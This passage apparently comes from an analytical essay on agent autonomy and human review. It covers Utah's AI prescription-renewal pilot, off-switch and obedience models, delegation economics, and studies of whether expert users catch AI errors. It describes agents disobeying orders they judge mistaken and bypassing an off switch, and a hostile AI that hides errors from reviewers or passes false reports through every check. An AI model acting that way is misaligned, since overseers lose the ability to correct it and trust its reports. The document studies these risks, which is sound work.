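Suppose, using invented rates, that each physician independently catches half of the wrong renewals and questions 8% of the good ones. Of 100 wrong renewals, the first physician approves 50. The second reviews the 50 rejected renewals and approves 25, so 75 of the 100 count as appropriate. Together they catch 25% of the wrong renewals, half as many as one physician alone. They also reject less than 1% of the good ones, down from 8%. The procedure therefore spares patients unnecessary delays but misses more of the agent's mistakes. Giving the second physician a random sample of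 approved cases as well, without revealing the first physician's verdict, would show how many errors the first had missed.

The state's slides instead report that clinicians agree with the agent as often as with each other. This suggests that the agent's decisions are within the normal range of medical opinion. It doesn't show that they are correct, since two doctors who lack the same laboratory result can both agree with the agent when it is wrong.

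The state's finding that the disagreements were generally low in risk is more reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that none were rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that there were no serious safety incidents. But Doctronic supplied the risk analyses, and they cover only cases in which a physician had noticed something.

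### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that each renewal calls for a fresh medical assessment to adjust doses, check for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

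The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch, that a physician was approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. It also noted that the board's role is advisory and invited the board to review the data.

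The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April. It is less convincing about what happens when physicians stop approving every renewal, which is the pilot's purpose. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May that human review would become episodic rather than continuous.

Reviewing a small sample of renewals misses most errors. If the agent makes 2,000 renewals in a month and 1% are wrong, 20 patients receive a wrong renewal. A 5% sample contains 100 renewals and has a 36% chance of including none of the 20. Even perfect reviewers would find only one on average, perhaps after the patient had taken the drug. A monthly sample can reveal that the agent has become much worse, but it can't make up for an individual patient's inability to judge their own renewal.

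Experts consulted before the launch had removed several risky drugs from the list but left flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards commented publicly, the May memorandum recommended removing it. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memorandum also proposed a doctor's visit at about 90 days, current laboratory results, and, before every renewal, questions about bleeding. According to the state's slides, one drug has come off the list. Outside doctors who considered the whole list had found a weakness that reviewers checking one patient at a time could easily miss, especially if few patients took that drug.

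The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state wanted both provisions removed for the pilot's renewals. Patients who can't judge a prescription especially need someone to be liable for it.

### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

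Relations between the board and the state improved over the summer. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an 18 June discussion of a possible working group, though one member complained that the debate had started with how to do this rather than whether to. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, later told Fierce Healthcare that a joint group had been set up.

Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in phase one after seven months. It described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them afterwards. Reports from the autumn don't confirm that phase two has begun. The agreement lasts 12 months from its signing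 in October 2025 and allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the pilot would have needed to continue past October 2026.

The state was expanding the programme by then. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among the new uses. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

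On 24 November the AI office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Phase one of the Doctronic pilot appears to meet that definition, but phases two and three do not, because a physician would look at a renewal only after the agent had issued it, if at all.

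## Should an agent have more freedom or less when its user cannot check it?

Utah put physicians between the agent and patients who couldn't judge a prescription. Most people who use an agent have no such expert. If they can't check the agent's work themselves, its developer has to decide whether the agent should do more or less on its own.

The case for less freedom is that errors nobody catches cause harm. A chartered accountant who lets an agent post entries alone can check the ledger in the evening and correct any mistakes, but the small firm's owner might first learn of a mistake from the tax office. Hospitals supervise more closely when an error would be hard to correct, which is especially true of errors the user can't see.

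The argument for more freedom is that a poor supervisor harms good work. If 95% of an agent's entries are correct, an owner who objects at random will object to a correct entry 95% of the time. The owner would spend evenings on approvals, delay correct work and stop few mistakes, while feeling protected. On this view, the agent should ask the owner only about private purchases and do the rest alone.

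### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled this choice as a simple game. A robot has a plan for helping a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to decide whether it can proceed. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it can only estimate the plan's value, while the human knows the true value.

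Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance that the plan is worth 100 to the human and a 5% chance that it is worth −1,000. Acting at once is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 95 if the human always decides correctly, because the human then stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human the robot never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever the plan could be either good or bad.

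Waiting helps the robot because the human's decision carries information about the plan's value. If the off switch instead shut the robot down at random half the time, regardless of the plan's value, waiting would be worth only half of 45, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, since the car's task is clear and a toddler would hardly understand a fault in its driving.

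Most users fall somewhere between the perfect judge and the toddler. For a robot whose estimate follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive:

Incentive to wait = σ² × (how steeply approval rises with the plan's value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

A robot should therefore defer more when it is unsure of its plan, especially to a human who tends to approve good plans and reject bad ones. It should defer less when it is confident and the human often overrules it for no good reason.

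Their imperfect human is unlike the firm's owner, because the human's mistakes get rarer as the stakes rise. At one level of noise, the human would block 27% of plans worth 100 but let through fewer than one in 10,000 of the plans worth −1,000. But an owner who doesn't know a tax rule can miss an expensive mistake as easily as a small one.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and allows any pattern of human error. The value of waiting then depends on how likely the plan is to be good, the average gain and loss, how often the human approves good plans (one minus the wrongful rejection rate), and how often the human rejects bad ones (the catch rate).

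Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. This is a reason not to make every agent so unsure of itself that it always asks. But an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

### The autonomy advantage

The off-switch game is played once, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from the same person. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot works out the person's preferences from the orders so far, then either carries out the latest order or does something else. Milli and colleagues define the **autonomy advantage** as the average extra value the robot produces compared with simply obeying.

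A robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Suppose the firm's owner has travel receipts filed by project but occasionally names the wrong one. An agent that has learned the pattern could file those receipts correctly, while an obedient one would repeat the owner's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model of the person and makes the best possible use of their orders never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person's orders are always the best ones.

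In the long run the advantage equals whatever the person loses by giving imperfect orders, so it is larger for less rational people. But their orders also reveal less about what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the person, the advantage for less rational people rose more slowly but reached a higher level. At first it may even be smaller than for a more rational person. A less competent user therefore seems to be a reason to give an agent more freedom in the long run, but a new agent with such a user has the least information to act on.

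The proof also assumes that the person's mistakes are random. Random mistakes average out over many orders, but repeated mistakes from a misunderstanding don't. If the owner always tells the agent to book the whole loan repayment as an expense, a hundred such orders could make the agent more certain that this is what the owner wants. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err in the simple way their model assumes.

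Milli and colleagues warn most strongly about robots whose models leave out something people care about. Suppose an agent weighs only tax saved and time spent, and its owner tells it not to claim a legal but unusual deduction because an audit would be stressful. The agent's model doesn't account for stress, so it would treat the order as a mistake and claim the deduction. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, but they still eventually gained the full advantage over robots that always obey.

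Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to do what was ordered. If they often would not, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and hurt the others only slightly.

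A robot can also misjudge how rational the person is. This mistake can change what the theoretically optimal robot does, but it doesn't affect a simpler robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders are most likely. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

This is good advice about orders, but an agent can work without asking for approval and still stop when told to. An owner who can't judge a ledger entry may still notice money leaving the bank account. Little is lost when the agent skips an approval that the owner can't give competently, but ignoring the owner's order to stop would remove a protection against everything the agent's model leaves out.

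### Delegating to someone better informed

Economists have long studied how a principal should use an agent who knows more. They usually worry less about the agent making mistakes than about it wanting something different, such as a larger budget or an easier job. In Bengt Holmström's approach, which began with *On The Theory of Delegation*, the principal limits the available decisions and lets the agent choose among them. For example, a company might let a manager approve any purchase up to a fixed sum. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best set of permitted decisions when the principal is uninformed and the agent is informed but biased.

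*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who knows little about the options does best to approve whatever the agent proposes, because choosing something else could turn out worse. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal keeps the right to decide.

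Suppose that in their model the principal would get 100 from the best project and an average of 80 from the one the agent prefers. The agent always knows the options. A principal who never knows them gets 80 with or without the right to overrule. A principal who knows them half the time and can overrule the agent gets 100 in those cases and 80 in the others, an average of 90. The right to overrule is therefore worth 10 to the half-informed principal and nothing to the uninformed one, before counting the time spent learning the options.

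Aghion and Tirole also argue for delegation on the grounds that people investigate less when a superior may overrule them. There is no obvious reason to expect this of an AI agent, so this argument is weak here. Their case for rubber-stamping also needs care, because in their model an agent who hasn't learned anything admits it and recommends doing nothing. An AI agent may propose a wrong entry with complete confidence, and a principal who rubber-stamps it will suffer the loss.

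The distinction between the two kinds of authority still describes approval screens well. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs, and argues that such a system can gain real authority even when managers keep the formal sign-off. Davidov was in the managers' position when he approved deleting what the agent described as temporary files.

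Researchers disagree about whether an uninformed principal should at least keep a veto. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between their aims is small relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. In the model in Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007), however, a veto can help even when the conflict is small, because it discourages the agent from proposing some poor projects.

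*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) has the model closest to an approval screen, because the only choice is yes or no. If the principal has no information and the agent's bias is small, the principal follows every recommendation, so the result is the same as full delegation. If the bias is large, the principal does better to keep the decision. A principal with some information of their own also does better to hear the recommendation and then decide. Economists disagree about vetoes in general, but for a yes-or-no decision, an uninformed sign-off adds nothing when the agent's aims are close to the user's.

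Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend the theory to AI agents whose accuracy and values are both uncertain. A user would need almost complete trust in the agent's judgement and near-perfect agreement with its values to hand over every decision, but much less to hand over one kind of decision. Many people, for example, use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fees. This difference between handing over all decisions and handing over one kind supports medicine's practice of granting trust task by task. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent may face different decisions from the ones its user would have faced. For instance, an agent with access to the firm's bank account can make kinds of mistake that an owner typing up receipts could not.

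### When is a review worth having?

The economists' agents are biased and the firm's agent is fallible, so a model of the firm needs an error rate. It also needs the two rates that measure checking ability, and the cost of the reviewer's time:

- e is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong.
- V is the value of a right action, and L is the loss from a wrong one.
- c is the reviewer's catch rate, and f is the wrongful rejection rate.
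- r is the cost of one review.

If a blocked action is worth nothing either way, the average value of one action is:

Acting alone: (1 − e)V − eL

With review: (1 − e)(1 − f)V − e(1 − c)L − r

Not acting: 0

Without r, the second line is the value of waiting that Wängberg and colleagues derived for the off-switch game.

Suppose the agent prepares a batch of the firm's accounts. In this invented example, a correct batch is worth $100, and 5% of batches contain an error. The accountant catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct batches. The owner catches 10% and wrongly rejects 10%. Each spends $5 worth of time on a review. An outside reviewer is as accurate as the accountant but costs $20. The table gives the average value of one batch, in dollars, for three sizes of loss.

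| Arrangement | Loss of $200 | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | 85 | 45 | −55 |
| The accountant reviews | 83.25 | 75.25 | 55.25 |
| The owner reviews | 71.50 | 35.50 | −54.50 |
| An outside reviewer checks | 68.25 | 60.25 | 40.25 |
| The agent does not act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument for more freedom is right when an error costs $200. The agent should then act alone for every user, though it makes little difference for the accountant. The owner's review causes a net loss of $13.50 a batch, because it wastes $9.50 of good work and $5 of time to prevent $1 of losses.

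When an error costs $1,000, the accountant should review the agent's work. The owner should pay the outside reviewer or, if there isn't one, let the agent act alone. When an error costs $3,000, the agent loses money on average whether it acts alone or with the owner's approval, so an owner with no outside reviewer should not let it do the job. The argument for less freedom is right in this case, but "less freedom" has to mean a better reviewer or no action, because more approvals by the owner would hardly help.

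The owner's review is never the best choice, whatever the size of the loss. Acting alone is worthwhile up to a loss of $1,900, and at every loss below that it beats the owner's review. The review does better than acting alone only above $2,900, where both lose money. This is because the owner blocks a tenth of the right batches and a tenth of the wrong ones, so the review acts like the lightning in the off-switch game.

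A review can be the best choice for some size of loss only if:

c − f > r ÷ ((1 − e)V)

The left side is the catch rate minus the wrongful rejection rate. This gap has to exceed about five percentage points for a $5 review and about 21 for a $20 review. The accountant and the outside reviewer each have a gap of 75 points, and the owner has none. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had a gap of about 23 points, so a $5 review by them would be the best choice for losses between roughly $1,200 and $2,600.

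The user's competence determines how useful their review is, and the stakes determine whether the agent may act without a good review. A rule that gives an agent more freedom as its user's ability falls, regardless of the stakes, would allow too much when the stakes are high, and the opposite rule would allow too little when they are low.

The results apply to one kind of mistake at a time. For private purchases, the owner might catch 90% of errors and wrongly reject only 2% of correct entries. At a loss of $1,000, the owner's review would then be worth $83.10, more than the accountant's. The model also does not include corrections. If the accountant could correct every caught error for free instead of just blocking it, each batch would be worth $4 more on average.

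### If nobody knows the error rate

The owner may have no good reason to believe that the agent's error rate is 5%. If an error loses $1,000, letting the agent act alone is worthwhile when the rate is below about 9%. The owner's review lowers that limit slightly, to 8.6%. The accountant's review raises it to about 31%, so the firm can badly underestimate the error rate without losing money on average.

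A competent reviewer also helps the firm learn the agent's error rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent errs in 2% of batches and a 10% chance that it errs in 32%, which still averages 5%. In 50 batches, the accountant would reject about three if the rate is 2% and 14 or 15 if it is 32%. The owner would reject about five in either case, because the owner objects equally often to right and wrong work. The owner could therefore review batches for years without learning which rate is correct.

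That information is valuable. At a loss of $1,000, the good agent acting alone is worth $78 a batch and the bad one loses $252. If the firm can't tell them apart, acting alone is worth $45 on average. If it could identify the bad agent and stop using it, the average would rise to $70.20, counting the bad agent as zero. So the owner has good reason to pay an outside reviewer for a trial period, even if the agent will later work alone.

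Higher stakes require a longer trial. At a loss of $3,000, acting alone is worthwhile only if the error rate is below about 3.2%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a reviewer who never misses an error would need to see about 92 correct batches in a row, compared with 32 at a loss of $1,000. This is the same calculation used for Utah's 250 renewals.

### If the errors are deliberate

The agent's errors so far have been accidents, which makes the reviewer's past catch rate a fair guide to the future. A hostile agent would put its errors where the reviewer doesn't look. If the accountant caught none of them, then at a loss of $3,000 the review would be worth −$64.75 instead of $55.25. That is worse than letting the agent act alone, because the accountant would still spend time and reject some good work. A hostile agent could also behave well until the stakes were high, which would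 make its earlier error rate misleading.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how a false report can pass every check a person can make. A designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient it works for is worth 1, treating any other patient is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer gives an AI a new fact about each patient that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the fact relates to the need for treatment.

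Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. An honest AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches what the designer already knows. The designer treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6 per patient. Without the AI, the designer would have treated nobody and lost nothing.

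A designer who knew more about the patients would leave the AI less room to lie. But the designer's only protection against the remaining lies, in this model, is to limit how many cases the AI influences. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI learns only a fact that singles out 1% of them, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. The same limit applies to how much an honest AI can help.

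In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) also plan for the worst case, with an agent whose preferences are unknown. They find that when decisions lie on a single scale, such as the size of a payment, the best rule is to permit one continuous range. A payment limit is such a rule, and the owner can set one without being able to judge individual payments. The limit has to cover total payments as well as single ones, or the agent could make many small harmful payments.

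Fudenberg and Liang deliberately assume an extreme opponent, one that knows the truth and wants the worst outcome. An ordinary accounts agent is much more likely to misunderstand a loan repayment than to misreport it on purpose. But errors can still become concentrated where reviewers don't look, even if nobody intends it. If a developer fixes only the mistakes that users report, later versions will mostly make mistakes that users miss. A catch rate measured on last year's errors would then overstate the share of this year's errors that users catch.

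## Do expert users catch more of an agent's mistakes?

In the accounts example, the accountant catches 80% of the agent's errors and the owner 10%, but those figures are invented. A competence-sensitive policy is of little use unless real experts have a similar advantage. The largest study of expertise among agent users measures how often they succeed rather than how often they catch errors. Much smaller experiments with planted errors measure this directly.

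### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had a Claude model read each transcript and rate the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around.

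The rating reflects a user's expertise in the task, not their job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and then catch the month-end case it gets wrong.

In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, each prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts therefore already let the agent do more between check-ins, without a policy requiring it. But much of the gap reflects differences in the work they do. After adjustment for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions. Experts' prompts therefore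 led to about 41% more actions than novices' after adjustment, compared with more than twice as many before it.

The same model also classified whether users achieved their goals. A "verified success" also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as in trouble if the transcript contained strong evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The results below compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by users in the same broad occupational group.

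| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate of verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. On most measures, nearly all of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Being a programmer by profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

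### Why success is not the same as catching errors

A session can count as a success because the user caught the agent's mistakes, because the agent made none, or because nobody noticed them. The builders of the Lovable sites with the inverted login guard presumably thought their sessions had gone well. A model reading the transcripts might have rated them successful too, since an error that neither the user nor the agent notices leaves little evidence there. Catching an error can also count against a session, because the failure score includes the user pushing back on the output.

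In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers inserted small, plausible bugs into some of the AI-written code that 917 students received. The students still completed 89.57% of their 2,636 sessions successfully, but this overall rate doesn't distinguish students who found the bug by reading the code from those who got past it some other way.

Verified success also depends on users' habits. Someone who runs tests and saves changes in the standard way leaves hard evidence of success, while a novice with an equally good result may close the window without leaving any. Managers had the highest verified success of any large occupation, but Anthropic suspects they may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. These habits affect the looser measure less, and novices still did worse on it, failing in 23% of sessions compared with 8–9% for intermediate users and above.

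Another problem is that one of the expertise rating's three signals is whether the user corrects the agent. A user who spots a mistake and has it fixed both looks more expert and is more likely to finish with working code. The study therefore can't show that experts catch more errors, since catching errors is part of how it identifies experts. A session that goes badly for other reasons could also make its user look like a novice.

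A model made both judgements from the same transcript, so a good general impression of a session could raise both, as it might when a committee rates a resident on many tasks at once. Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records of activity and with the labels of a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions. Many sessions were too long and complex to use human labels as the standard. Two models may also make the same mistakes, just as supervisors can agree on a biased rating.

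Novices gave up on troubled sessions about three times as often as other users, and the model's misreadings are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The study is good evidence that people who understand a problem get more out of an agent, but only indirect evidence about what share of its mistakes they catch.

### Does using agents a lot make people better at checking them?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at experience with the tool instead of expertise in the task. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between one prompt and its next stop.

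Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a new user who sees a bad command can refuse it at the approval prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. Interruptions could therefore rise simply because users have stopped blocking commands at the prompt.

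Most interruptions also had little to do with errors. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed context or a correction, so a catch rate can't be calculated from these figures.

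The users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time of publication meant averaging about five a day. Many of those users were probably professional programmers, and some may have been good at checking code before they used Claude Code.

Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agentic tools and fixing planted defects, perhaps because users seldom learn which mistakes they missed. In a survey of 73 users reported in *Babysitting AI Agents*, those who had encountered a particular kind of failure tended to consider it more noticeable, which suggests that encountering specific failures matters more than hours of use. They also thought more severe failures were harder to notice. The survey recorded users' impressions but did not test what they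 noticed.

Doctors who have used decision software before seem to lose slightly less accuracy when they see an AI system's predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the predictions lowered the accuracy of 181 clinicians new to such tools by 12 percentage points and that of 78 who had used them before by nine. When the system withheld some of its predictions, the experienced clinicians returned to their unaided accuracy, while the newcomers recovered only three of their 12 points. The clinicians reported only whether they had ever used such a tool, so the experienced group may also have differed in medical skill.

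### Experiments in which the errors are known

The February 2026 experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* come closest to the situation of someone using an agent. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. In one task of the first study, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

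In the last study, each participant judged four correct and four incorrect answers, half with the original display and half with the redesigned one. Accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the redesign. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. Accuracy rose only because wrongful rejections of correct answers fell from two to none. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

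These experiments show that people who know agents well, have a browser open and are looking for errors can still miss nearly half of them. The experiments had no novice group, so they can't show how much expertise helps.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports even lower figures for a human working with a lead agent and several subordinate agents at an X-ray facility. In three experiments, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' recorded errors. Not all the others were human misses, because another agent often found the error first. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

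Medicine has the best comparisons between novices and experts, most of them in studies of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. To separate errors caused by this bias from those people would have made anyway, researchers often count the cases in which someone's judgement was right until they saw the machine's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this measure to a 2012 review.

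*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

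When the suggestions were correct, the groups of radiologists performed too similarly to tell apart. Both checking rates can be roughly estimated by counting a right rating despite a wrong suggestion as a catch, and a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion as a wrongful rejection. The catch rate was then 28 points higher than the wrongful rejection rate for the very experienced group and six points higher for the middle group, but the two rates were about equal for the inexperienced group. Like the owner reviewing accounts, the inexperienced radiologists departed from good and bad suggestions about equally often. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

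A study of real software found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm et al., 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. In half of the scans, the program marked at least one harmless vessel. Trainees in their first year of neuroradiology rated those vessels as certainly normal 63% of the time without the program and 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among qualified radiologists and stayed at 63% among specialist neuroradiologists.

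Each group had only three readers, so one unusual reader could have changed its result. The program also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A user who checks the program's work poorly may still be better off with it, especially when a missed aneurysm is more dangerous than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

Wrong AI advice also harmed beginners more in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, though the gap was smaller. It lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

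### Where experience did not help

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians enough evidence to see that an AI system was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well for everyone, with 70% recovering if they took it and 20% if they didn't. After each decision, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.

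The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, but they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier study.

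Following the label helped hide the error. A physician who rarely gives the drug to "less sensitive" patients sees few of them recover on it, and so gets little evidence against the label. An owner who never looks at the categories an agent handles alone has the same problem.

The physicians had no experience to draw on because both the disease and the drug were invented. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been a reasonable response to an unfamiliar illness. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that expertise is useless, but they suggest that a medical degree does little to help doctors catch an AI's mistakes on unfamiliar problems. This matters because, as Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) point out in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, clinicians are likely to consult AI about the complex or ill-defined problems on which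 they should trust their own judgement least.

General training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given the errors scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Because every participant had been trained, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without the training.

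Experts can also be wrong when they overrule a machine. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where it contradicted their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When they rejected it, the professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, the senior residents in 14 of 30 and the junior residents in eight of 48. Senior residents were therefore right much more often than junior residents when they rejected the AI's diagnosis, but the professors, who rejected it more often, did not do visibly better than the senior residents. The AI was usually right in these disagreements, so rejecting its diagnosis was risky for all three groups.

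*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, reports that experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had supported the correct one. The P value was 0.042, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. But people in general often reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and from the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

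Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found similarly mixed results. Of ten that examined how expertise affects clinicians' decisions, five found that experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it leaves out experiments as small as those on mammograms and aneurysms, where experts had the clearest advantage. Small studies with striking results are more likely to overstate an effect, so the true advantage of expertise may well be smaller than those two suggest.

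### Recognising an error without stopping it

To catch a mistake, a user has to suspect something, run a check that could expose it, read the result correctly and then act. Dissanayake and colleagues saw people fail at each of the first three steps. Some participants ran generic checks that would not detect the defect. Others never produced evidence that would have revealed it, and a few had the evidence but misread it.

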